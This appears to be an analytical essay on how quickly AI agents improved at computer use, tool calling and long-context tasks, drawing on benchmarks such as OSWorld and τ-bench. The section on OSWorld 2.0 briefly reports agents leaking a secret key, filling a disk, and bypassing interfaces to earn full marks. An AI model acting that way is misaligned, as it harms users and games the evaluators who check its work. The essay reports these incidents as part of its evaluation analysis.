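Across the whole leaderboard, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. These declines correspond to half-lives of about 24 and 17 months, much longer than in the invented example. But the leading model kept improving during this period, whereas a human baseline is fixed.

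### How the choice of benchmarks biases the record

People who build benchmarks want them to stay useful for a while, so they look for tasks that models currently fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends tasks on which the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. A low first score is therefore partly by design, and is weak evidence that developers have neglected the capability. A benchmark also attracts more interest if models may soon make progress on it. METR thought it plausible that this had biased its own comparison towards fast-moving domains. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Work that nobody can score cheaply tends to be missing from the record.

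Some tasks look hard only because they are broken. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and had experts review the ones that leading models usually failed. They rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as faulty. In one case, the scoring script required particular wording in log messages that the instructions did not mention. Faults like this lower the highest score a model can honestly reach, so when scores stop rising at 85%, the missing 15 points may be due entirely to faulty tasks.

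Another bias is that people remember the abilities that seemed hopeless and then improved quickly, while those that stayed poor are rarely written about. Research samples can have the same problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected 190 benchmarks from 61 model developer reports, but kept only those of the 190 that appeared in at least five reports. This makes sense for studying saturation, which the paper found to be high or very high in 29 of its final 60 benchmarks. But it removes tests that developers tried once and dropped, some of which may have covered abilities that never improved. It would be fairer to list every benchmark with a low score on a particular date and follow all of them.

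Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are too close to tell apart but still well below the ceiling. Stagnation can end when developers change their methods, so scores that stay flat at 20% are poor evidence that an ability has reached its limit.

Some benchmarks keep their questions private to stop them leaking into training data. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, so they could easily have missed a difference. Giving the models new questions of the same kind is a more convincing check for leaks.

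Organisers also revise their tests, as OSWorld's have done, and a jump in scores between versions can look like progress. Running some of the same models on both versions helps prevent this mistake. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it remeasured many newer models but kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, which suggests the new tasks had not created the trend.

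In Shi and colleagues' experiment, scores varied less between harnesses than between models. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models differed by 45 percentage points, and the best and worst harnesses by about 9. A 9-point difference is still enough to distort a comparison over time. If a better harness had supplied 9 of the 60 points in the invented example, excluding them would reduce the log-odds gain from 2.6 to 2.2 and the surplus over the comparison domain from 1.6 to 1.2.

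## Computer use since 2024

Computer use is unusually well documented for a neglected capability. Xie and colleagues published the OSWorld benchmark in April 2024, half a year before Anthropic released its first computer-use model, so there are scores from before and after developers turned to the capability. The benchmark also includes a human baseline.

Commercial agents work in the same loop as OSWorld's test, in which the model sees a screenshot, chooses a mouse or keyboard action, and gets a new screenshot. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a version in which the model also receives earlier screenshots and actions, and writes out its reasoning before each step. The loop ends when the task looks finished or the model needs the user, for example to enter a password.

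### Why models did so badly at first

A mistake at any step can ruin the task. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld found that the benchmark's median task takes at least six actions, such as clicks or keystrokes. If each action succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, a model would complete about 5% of six-action tasks, which was GPT-4o's score. To complete 86% of them, it would need to succeed at each action about 97.5% of the time. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so this calculation is only a rough illustration, but it suggests why a model that handled most single steps could still fail at nearly every task.

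Many of the early mistakes were inaccurate clicks. A small button may be 20 pixels wide on a screen 2,000 pixels across, so a model can choose the right button and still miss it. In a July 2025 comparison, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model without special training in computer use, completed 23.0% of OSWorld tasks on its own and 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to find items on a screen. Both results appear in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results by a company that sells its own agents. The difference suggests that inaccurate clicks mattered a lot, but the two set-ups differed in other ways too, so better clicking may not explain all of it.

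Models also had little knowledge of how particular programs and websites work. OpenAI tried its first agent ten times on each of several tasks. It created a shopping list in a to-do app all ten times, but succeeded only four times with an unfamiliar text editor, where it went through a lot of trial and error. On a site for hiring venues, it succeeded three times with a plain request. It succeeded eight times when the request gave exact hours and suggested looking in the filters section, a hint that a person who had used a few booking sites would hardly need.

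### When developers turned to it

Before October 2024, developers mostly built special environments with custom tools to suit the model, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*. This probably explains much of the neglect, since a model that could call a purpose-built tool did not need to use a mouse.

Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use ordinary software. The model learned to count the pixels from the edges of the screen to the place it had to click, which Anthropic describes as critical. It practiced on a few simple programs without internet access, and the researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model that worked from screenshots alone. It still couldn't drag or zoom, and it could miss a notification that appeared between two screenshots.

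The seven-point lead matters even though the best score in Xie and colleagues' original experiments had already been 12.2%. The model with that score read a text description of the screen, an easier form of input that many real programs do not supply properly.

OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent followed in January 2025. It combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning and scored 38.1% on OSWorld, compared with 5% for GPT-4o and a previous best of 22.0%. Some of the difference came from allowing the agent more actions per task. When OSWorld's maintainers later reran OpenAI's model with the original limit of 15 actions, it scored 26.0%. That is still about five times GPT-4o's score, even though the two models have related vision, which suggests that GPT-4o scored low in 2024 mainly because it lacked training in computer use.

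Results for open models fit the same pattern. In the July 2025 reruns, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored 5.0%. A version of OpenCUA built on an older Qwen model a tenth that size, and trained on recordings of people using computers, scored 23.1%. OpenCUA and ByteDance's UI-TARS were the two most successful systems whose technical details were public. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, attributes their success mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers.

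Anthropic turned to computer use no later than October 2024. It mentions a great deal of trial and error before the breakthrough, but doesn't say when that work began or how many people were involved.

### Practice on thousands of virtual desktops

Neither company published its training method in any detail. *COMPUTERRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that is probably similar in outline. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, started from open models.

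Reinforcement learning needs several attempts at every task, and each attempt at a desktop task is slow because programs have to load and the model has to wait for each new screen. OSWorld's virtual machines used a lot of processor time, and froze or lost their network connections when many ran at once. Lai and colleagues built lighter virtual machines and spread them over many computers under one controller, so that several thousand desktops could run in parallel. They also ran data collection and training separately, so that neither had to wait for the other.

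The training had three stages:

1. *Imitation.* Several commercial models attempted a set of tasks, each with a script to check the result. Lai and colleagues kept the successful attempts and trained their own model on them. For tasks that no model had solved, they let a randomly chosen model pick each next action, because different models tended to fail in different places. They ended up with more than 180,000 correct steps.
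2. *Reinforcement learning.* The model practised on the virtual desktops, with scripts to score its attempts.
3. *Restoring variety.* After a while the model's attempts became too alike, leaving little to learn from comparing them. Lai and colleagues then trained it on varied successes saved from the previous stage, and went back to reinforcement learning.

A model with only nine billion parameters scored 48.1% on OSWorld in August 2025. Its developers credit reinforcement learning with a 64% relative improvement, which would put the model at roughly 30% after imitation alone. OSWorld's maintainers ran the model themselves in September and measured 48.0%.

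A small model passed OpenAI's first result within seven months, but it had help that OpenAI's agent did not. Lai and colleagues used a language model to write functions for common programs, and their agent could call one of these instead of clicking through menus. This seems to have saved a lot of work. In Yutori's copy of the results, cutting the limit from 50 actions to 15 lowered the score of Lai and colleagues' model by about one point and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 15. Lai and colleagues also trained on virtual machines adapted from OSWorld's own, with functions for the same sort of programs, so the model might do noticeably worse on other software. The first stage relied on commercial models that could already do part of the work, which the first company to work on a neglected capability would not have.

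### How fast the gap closed

The table gives the main results. The first four come from the original test and the rest from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version that XLANG Lab introduced in July 2025.

| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4o, from screenshots | 5.0% |
| April 2024 | Best system, from a text description | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
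| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, best of ten attempts | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from the paper that introduced *OSWorld 2.0*. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's own documents, gives 83.4%. Anthropic reported 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, one point below the official run. Alibaba claims 86.1% for its Qwen3.8-Max, according to the results site Steel.dev. The company Intelligence Indeed had the highest official score up to August 2026, 90.2%, with an agent that could also write and run code.

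The date when AI agents passed the students' 72.36% depends on whether multiple attempts and running code are allowed. Agent S3 passed it in December 2025 by making ten attempts and choosing among them, while a version with one attempt scored 66.0%. An agent from Lenovo passed it in February 2026 with one attempt, though it could run code. In April 2026 two models passed it with one attempt and without running code. One of them, H Company's Holo3, was a fairly small model built for computer use. Catching up with the students therefore took 14 to 18 months from Anthropic's launch, or 20 to 24 months from the publication of OSWorld.

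Between October 2024 and October 2025, the best single model's score rose from 14.9% to 62.9%. This closed 84% of the gap to the students, which means the gap had a half-life of 4.6 months. Starting from GPT-4o's 5.0% in April 2024 gives a half-life of 6.4 months. The work began at an unknown date before October 2024, and perhaps before April, so the half-life could be even longer if measured from when a company decided to work on computer use.

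In log-odds, scores rose by about 0.2 a month from April 2024 to October 2025 and by about 0.14 a month from then until August 2026, with no sudden acceleration. But Anthropic was presumably already working on computer use during the first six months, and there are no OSWorld scores from before April 2024, so the series has no period of real neglect to compare these rates with.

General improvement can explain part of the rise. With 15 actions, o3, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, completed 9.1% of the tasks, which is 0.6 higher in log-odds than GPT-4o. OpenAI's computer-use model, which was several months older than o3, completed 26.0%, a gain of 1.9 in log-odds over GPT-4o. That leaves about 1.3 to be explained by training for computer use. With 100 actions, the remainder was only 0.4, because o3 improved a lot when it had more chances to correct itself. A third estimate, 0.9, comes from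 comparing o3's 23.0% with the 42.9% that Lai and colleagues cite for a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained for computer use. That comparison mixes results from different testers, and possibly different versions of the test.

All three estimates are positive, so targeted training did advance computer use. XLANG Lab took o3's result as a sign that better general training would also help, and both kinds of training seem to matter. The case for catch-up is weaker when computer use is compared with software engineering rather than with human performance, since METR found that time horizons in the two areas grew at similar rates in 2025.

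### How much of the gain is computer use

Most OSWorld tasks are simple, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation or filling an image's background with green. Only about 12% need more than 20 actions, and the students took a median of two minutes. Two researchers at Epoch AI examined the test when the best scores were near 70%. One classified every task, and the other checked a random sample.

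Epoch found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet, the model can find out which file is open and edit it with a script. Epoch saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for this kind of work, and some models did so even when their harness included no tool for running code. Part of the rise in OSWorld scores may therefore come from better coding, which developers had never neglected.

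But coding can't account for all of the progress. Even if Claude Fable 5 solved every one of the 45% of tasks that a model can do largely with commands, it would still have had to solve about three quarters of the others to reach 86%. Epoch also accepts that much of the progress reflects better computer use.

About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. Some had a wrong stored answer. Others had a scoring script that was too strict, such as one that required a rental car to be booked from noon although the instructions gave no time of day. Some scripts were too lax. In one task, a user asked the model to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, and the script accepted any smaller zoom level, including an unreadable 10%. If every error made a task impossible, the highest score a model could get without exploiting errors would be about 90%, which Intelligence Indeed's agent has reached. Since some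 errors help the model, and the maintainers keep correcting the test, the highest possible score is uncertain. Differences of a few points between the leading systems probably mean very little.

The test also changed during this period. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, which may become easier, harder or impossible to use. Epoch says that the July 2025 revision changed most of the instructions and scoring scripts, and that the maintainers have since altered another 10% of the instructions. XLANG Lab describes a more cautious revision, in which a team of about ten people dealt with some 300 reported problems, mostly by correcting the scripts, and reworded a task only when they had to. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless many of the rewordings were tiny.

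Corrections like these would tend to raise scores, because they stop the test from marking good work as wrong. But in the one direct comparison, OpenAI's first agent scored 38.1% on the old test and at most 31.3% in the maintainers' reruns on the new one, although OpenAI may have allowed more actions or used a better harness to get the higher score. The revision matters more for the human baseline, because the students took the old test, errors included, and XLANG Lab kept their 72% as the reference level. They would presumably score higher on the corrected tasks, so it isn't clear whether models are better than the students at this work, or by how much.

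### What agents still fail at

In June 2026 XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0*, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to claim travel expenses. The agent must read a guide to the company's old claims website, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent also has to ask the user, simulated by another language model, before it submits anything.

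Epoch AI distinguishes two metrics for the benchmark. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes all of them, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 95%, independently, would have a partial score of 95% but complete only 25% of the tasks. At 97% per checkpoint, it would complete 44%. Real failures cluster in certain tasks, so actual results don't follow this formula, but a small gain in reliability can still produce a large gain in full completion.

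The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%, at about $25 per task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

The failures differ from those of 2024. XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that the agents could click and write code well enough, but lost track of the task as a whole:

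- They forgot conditions that the user had set, or details they had read many steps earlier.
- They missed new information. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule, and agents carried on with the old one.
- They guessed where they should have asked the user.
- They submitted work without checking it. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

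Agents still had trouble with moving content because they worked from still screenshots. On a travel site with a moving pop-up, an agent saw the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. Anthropic had described this limit when it launched its first computer-use model in 2024. Better training alone may not remove it, because the agent needs to see the screen more often or react faster.

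Some agents also caused damage or took shortcuts. One published a project that included a secret access key it had left in a file. Another filled almost all the remaining disk space to finish an audio task. In trials of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for instance by pulling data from a web page's internal code. OSWorld's original scoring is based only on the final state of the machine, so an agent could get full marks despite behaviour that a user would not accept.

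Scores on the new test have already risen a good deal. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which mixes official and self-reported results, gives partial scores of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI says that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI seems to have published no full-completion score for either model. Anthropic's launch table gives Claude Fable 5.1 a full-completion score of 41.7%, according to the software company Vellum.

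These results do not all come from the same version of the test. Anthropic used tasks that the benchmark's developers had revised in August. Claude Fable 5's partial score on them was 72.9%, compared with 66.1% in an earlier Anthropic table, so several points of the apparent progress may come from the revision. Steel.dev lists three partial scores for GPT-5.6 Sol: 62.6%, which OpenAI reported at launch; 62.7%, from a run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark; and 65.7%, which OpenAI later reported for a subset of tasks that work offline.

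The highest full-completion score up to November 2026 is 44.3%, with a partial score of 77.7%, listed for Claude Opus 5 in the results table on Snorkel AI's page *OSWorld 2.0*. The table also lists the same model at the same effort setting with 31.4% full completion and a partial score of 68.3%. Snorkel does not explain the difference, though the August revision may be the cause. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6%, so the gain in log-odds is 1.1 with the higher figure and 0.6 with the lower one. Either would be a large improvement for one generation of models within a few months. On OSWorld-Verified, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 score within a tenth of a point of each other.

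## Tool calling from prompts to trained skill

Tool calling lets a model call functions in other software directly instead of using a mouse. It requires at least three skills: writing each call in a valid format, choosing the right function and values, and doing both throughout a conversation while following the business's rules. Models could dependably write calls in a valid format about 14 months after OpenAI released its first models trained to call functions, but reliability over a whole conversation was still a clear weakness in early 2026.

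### One call, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a user looking for all orders from May of last year that the shop fulfilled but delivered late.

1. The program that runs the model sends it the request, today's date and a description of a function named `query`. The description lists the fields that the function needs and what each may contain. A condition, for instance, consists of a column, an operator such as `>` and a value.
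2. The model returns the function's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a common text format for data. Here the conditions might be that the order date falls in May 2023 and that `delivered_at` is later than `expected_delivery_date`.
3. The program runs the query on the shop's database.
4. The program sends the result back to the model, which then calls another function or answers the user.

The model only writes text, so the program can check a call, or ask the user to confirm it, before running it. But checking the format won't catch every mistake. If the model writes 2022 instead of 2023, the call is still valid and the user gets the wrong orders.

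### From prompts to training

In 2022, *ReAct*, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, showed that a prompt could get a model to call tools by having it write some reasoning, then an action, and read the result before continuing. Two projects in 2023 trained models to call tools instead. *Toolformer*, by Schick and colleagues, had a model insert possible calls into ordinary text, kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on those. *Gorilla*, by Patil and colleagues, trained a model on instructions paired with calls to machine-learning libraries.

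OpenAI turned the idea into a product in June 2023. It had trained new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognise when a request needed a function and to answer with matching JSON, according to its announcement, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). If a user asked about the weather in Boston, the model would produce a call to `get_current_weather`. Willison wrote on launch day that this was effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. The work must have begun earlier, since OpenAI already had an early version of ChatGPT plugins, which also let the model call outside tools.

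Training data for tool calling is unusually easy to make. OpenAI's tutorial *Fine tuning with function-calling* starts with only a list of functions for controlling a drone. GPT-4o writes sample requests and the correct calls for them, and the developer trains a model on these pairs.

Trained tool calling also worked better than prompted tool calling. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models consistently did better on customer-service tasks with built-in function calling than with ReAct-style text.

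### Making invalid calls impossible

The first trained models often got the format wrong when the required structure was complicated. gpt-4-0613, one of the models from the June 2023 launch, matched the structure less than 40% of the time on OpenAI's own test. In August 2024, a new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on complicated structures, reached 93%. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effects of other differences between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

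OpenAI closed the last seven points with constrained decoding, which changes how software picks the model's words. A model produces text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. With constrained decoding, the software first converts the function's description, or schema, into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. After each token, it works out which tokens could come next under those rules and sets the probability of all the others to zero:

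p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all valid tokens) if t is valid, and 0 otherwise

As an invented example, suppose a field must contain a number, and the model assigns a 60% probability to a quotation mark, 30% to the digit 4 and 10% to the digit 7. The software removes the quotation mark, which leaves 75% for the 4 and 25% for the 7. The output will be a number, but if the right answer was 7, it will probably be the wrong number.

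With this method, the new GPT-4o scored 100% on the test. Exceptions still occur outside it, such as when the model refuses a request, reaches its length limit halfway through the JSON, or makes several calls at once.

OpenAI also offered constrained decoding for function calls on its older models, including gpt-4-0613. Developers could therefore get valid calls, without retraining, from a model that had failed more than half of the test. This is an extreme case of a low score being a poor predictor of how long a fix will take.

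The method wasn't new either. Willison points out that free tools such as jsonformer already used it with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These tools need to control the choice of each token, so outside developers couldn't use them to get the same guarantee from OpenAI's models. In its forum post *Introducing Structured Outputs*, OpenAI acknowledged that mismatched output had been a challenge since it released function calling, and that the fix was among its most requested features. The 14-month wait probably had more to do with priorities and engineering than with an unsolved research problem.

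### Choosing the right call and following the rules

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, from the group behind Gorilla, tests whether models produce the right function call. In 2024, according to Yao, Shinn and colleagues, it gave the model all the information it needed in a single instruction. Its third version added multi-turn conversations, which *MUA-RL* (2025) uses to test a model trained by reinforcement learning to interact with users. Scores from before and after that change aren't comparable.

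Customers rarely supply everything at once, and they may want something the company doesn't allow. τ-bench, developed at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, tests how agents handle both problems. In each task, GPT-4 plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. For example, one airline customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking. At the end, a script checks that the database is in the one correct state and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. An agent can break a rule, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

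GPT-4o was the best model in June 2024, with 61.2% of the 115 shop tasks and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined one attempt at each shop task and found 36 failures that were the agent's fault. The main causes were:

- *Wrong values or information (55%).* One customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter, and the agent picked the wrong lamp from the stock list.
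- *Wrong decisions (25%).* The shop's policy allows one exchange per order. An agent exchanged the first item straight away and then couldn't exchange the second.
- *Unfinished requests (19%).* A customer wanted a wrong address corrected in every order, and the agent stopped after checking one.

Invalid format isn't among these causes, so constrained decoding would have done little for GPT-4o here. GPT-4o was also weak at following rules. When the researchers removed the policy, its score in the shop fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests it had been relying mostly on common sense. At the airline, where the rules on baggage and refunds are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

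### Measuring reliability with pass^k

A company that serves thousands of customers needs an agent that succeeds every time, not just on average. τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If c out of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

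where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. With three successes in four attempts, for example, three of the six possible pairs are free of failures, so pass^2 is 50%.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If eight customers came with the same problem, the agent would more likely than not fail at least one of them.

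A 90% average can also come from an agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, which gives it a pass^8 of 90%. That agent is much easier to use because the company can identify the requests it fails and send them to a person.

GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, it would have scored only 2%. It must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, so its failures came partly from inconsistency and partly from tasks that were too hard for it.

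### The jump on τ²-bench telecom

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025) added a phone company whose customers have tools of their own. If a customer's mobile data doesn't work because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent can't switch the mode off and has to get the customer to do it. Of the four models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 49%, and GPT-4.1 scored 34%. In a version where the agent controlled the phone directly, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher, so a good deal of the difficulty came from guiding another person.

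Two months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 96.7%. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

| Domain | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56.0% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Shop | 74.0% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Phone company | 34.0% | 58.2% | 96.7% |

The rise from 49% to 97% in two months overstates the change, because the best available model was already better than the published results showed. Barres and colleagues hadn't tested o3, which had come out in April and scored 58.2% when OpenAI ran it.

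The rise from o3 to GPT-5 is still very large, about 3.0 in log-odds. Over the same period, the shop score rose by less than 0.1 and the airline score fell by about one task out of 50. General improvement in tool calling should have raised all three.

Some of the difference may come from faulty tests. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made a mistake that ruined the task in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of shop conversations, but only 6% of phone company conversations. In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions in all three domains. Errors like these would have kept an agent from scoring close to 100% on the airline tasks, but they don't fully explain why a better model stayed at 65%.

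The phone tasks are also much easier to train on. Software can combine small faults, such as airplane mode being on, into 2,285 tasks, each with an automatic check, and Sierra published the code. OpenAI wrote that it had "worked hard to improve tool calling" but didn't say what it trained on, so targeted training is a plausible explanation that outsiders can't confirm. Leaks do happen with this family of tests. In December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, withdrew one agent's results because its prompts contained examples from the test.

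GPT-5 failed only 3.3% of the phone domain's 114 tasks, or about four, which left little to measure. Voice agents still had much room to improve. Sierra reported that they completed 26–38% of tasks on a noisy line with interruptions, while text models completed about 54% without reasoning and about 85% with it. Barres wrote on his website in May 2026 that in about eight months voice agents had closed most of their gap with non-reasoning text models. They would still be far below the 85% that text models reached with reasoning.

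### Tests with many tools

τ-bench has just 28 tools, and the agent sees the ones it needs from the start. Office software can involve hundreds. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for describing tools to models, has made it easier to build tests on that scale. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) offers agents 527 tools for 95 tasks. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks and 220 tools, and deliberately includes plausible tools that don't help with the task at hand.

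*The Tool Decathlon* (2025) has 108 tasks across 32 applications, often with vague instructions like those a real user might give. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 27 rounds of tool calls per task. The best model in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. The models had trouble keeping track of long histories and handling errors the tools returned.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that works for a bank and has to discover most of its tools by reading. It starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in a collection of 698 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. The best score was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. When the researchers gave the models exactly the documents each task required, the best score rose only to 39.7%, from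 Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in applying the rules and carrying out the right steps. No model solved more than 13.4% of the tasks on all four attempts (pass^4).

Researchers have since begun training agents specifically for reliability. *CAST*, published in August 2026, presents a method for training agents to make long series of tool calls reliably, and measures the result with pass^k. One of its two tests varies the customers' behaviour and adds a telehealth service.

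The scores on the bank tasks and *The Tool Decathlon* come from 2025 models, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Given what happened on the phone company tasks, it would be risky to assume that scores of 25% or 39% still hold in late 2026.

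## Long context from retrieval to reasoning

An agent that makes dozens of tool calls builds up a long history, but it can use only the part that fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In late 2023, Claude 2.1's window held 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. By March 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all offered windows of a million tokens, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). Models soon became good at finding a single sentence in a very long text. They took longer to get good at combining facts from many parts of the text, and their published scores for this are still much lower.

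### Why long inputs were hard

Language models process each token by comparing it with all the tokens before it, an operation called attention. An input of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons in each of the model's many layers. Each layer therefore makes about 8 million comparisons for an input of 4,000 tokens and 500 billion for an input of a million tokens, which is 62,500 times as many for an input 250 times as long.

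The model also has to store numbers for every token it has read. Suppose it has 80 layers and keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each. A million tokens would then take about 328 gigabytes, or about four times the memory of an 80-gigabyte AI chip.

Word order causes a different problem. Attention on its own ignores order, so developers have to tell the model where each token stands. Many models use rotary position encoding, which groups the numbers representing a token into pairs and turns each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position m:

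angle = m × b^(−2i/d)

Here i is the index of each pair, starting from 0, d is how many numbers there are, and b is a constant, originally 10,000. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, and that difference indicates how far apart the tokens are.

With 128 numbers, the fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token, while the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn. In a model trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair never turns more than 27 degrees. If a user submits 32,768 tokens, that pair turns as far as 217 degrees. Such angles never occurred in training, and the model's output can become nonsense.

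Suitable training text was also scarce. Few documents run to thousands of pages, and fewer still have endings that depend on details from the beginning. Developers can join short documents together, but then the model learns that distant text is usually irrelevant.

### How developers lengthened the window

The position problem turned out to be easy to fix. To stretch a window from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, a developer can divide every position by eight, which keeps all the angles within the range seen in training. But the fastest pair then turns only 7 degrees from one token to the next, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish. Raising b from 10,000 to about 82,700 avoids this, because it slows the slowest pair by a factor of eight and leaves the fastest unchanged. Other methods treat fast and slow pairs separately.

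After rescaling, developers usually continue training the model on longer texts, such as books and whole code repositories. They do most of the pretraining on short texts and switch to longer ones only towards the end, because long texts take much more compute. They also keep some short texts in the training data so that the model doesn't get worse at ordinary requests.

Training on long texts doesn't guarantee that a model practises using distant information, so developers add tasks that require it. A program can insert a passage into a long text and generate a question about it with a known answer. These tasks suit reinforcement learning because the program can produce any number of them and score the answers. Developers can also use real documents. Anthropic trained Claude 2.1 on feedback about long-document tasks that its users valued, such as summarising a company's stock-market filing.

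To get round the memory limit, developers split the input across many chips. Each chip holds one stretch of the text and passes its stored numbers on to the next, until every chip has seen everything. This gives exactly the same result as a single huge chip would. For each token, attention computes a weighted average,

output = Σ (e^s × v) / Σ e^s

where s measures how relevant an earlier token is and v is the information it carries. A chip can add up both sums piece by piece as the numbers arrive. Sixteen chips would each need to store about 20 of the 328 gigabytes. The number of comparisons stays the same, so long inputs remain expensive. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic charged twice the normal input price for requests above 200,000 tokens.

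### Finding one sentence

In November 2023 Greg Kamradt published a test of Claude 2.1 that became known as "needle in a haystack". He took a long document of Paul Graham's essays about startups and inserted a sentence recommending a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. He asked the model what the most fun thing to do in San Francisco was.

Claude 2.1 scored 27%, often replying that the essays did not answer the question. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (December 2023) reports that one added sentence raised the score to 98%. Anthropic started the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and had the model continue from there.

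That is a gain of 4.9 in log-odds, slightly more than the whole rise on OSWorld between April 2024 and August 2026, and it took no training. The model could already find the sentence, so the gain came from elicitation. Anthropic thinks Claude was reluctant to rely on a sentence that looked out of place because it had been trained not to answer when a document gave too little support. To check this, Anthropic asked about a line that belonged to one of the essays, and shuffled the essays so that the line appeared at different depths. Claude answered correctly at every depth without the extra sentence.

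The control test supports Anthropic's explanation, but its results are a little puzzling. Anthropic says the extra sentence also improved answers to questions about lines that belonged in the text, and reports 90–95% accuracy for this example. But if Claude had already answered correctly at every depth, the extra sentence could not have improved its accuracy.

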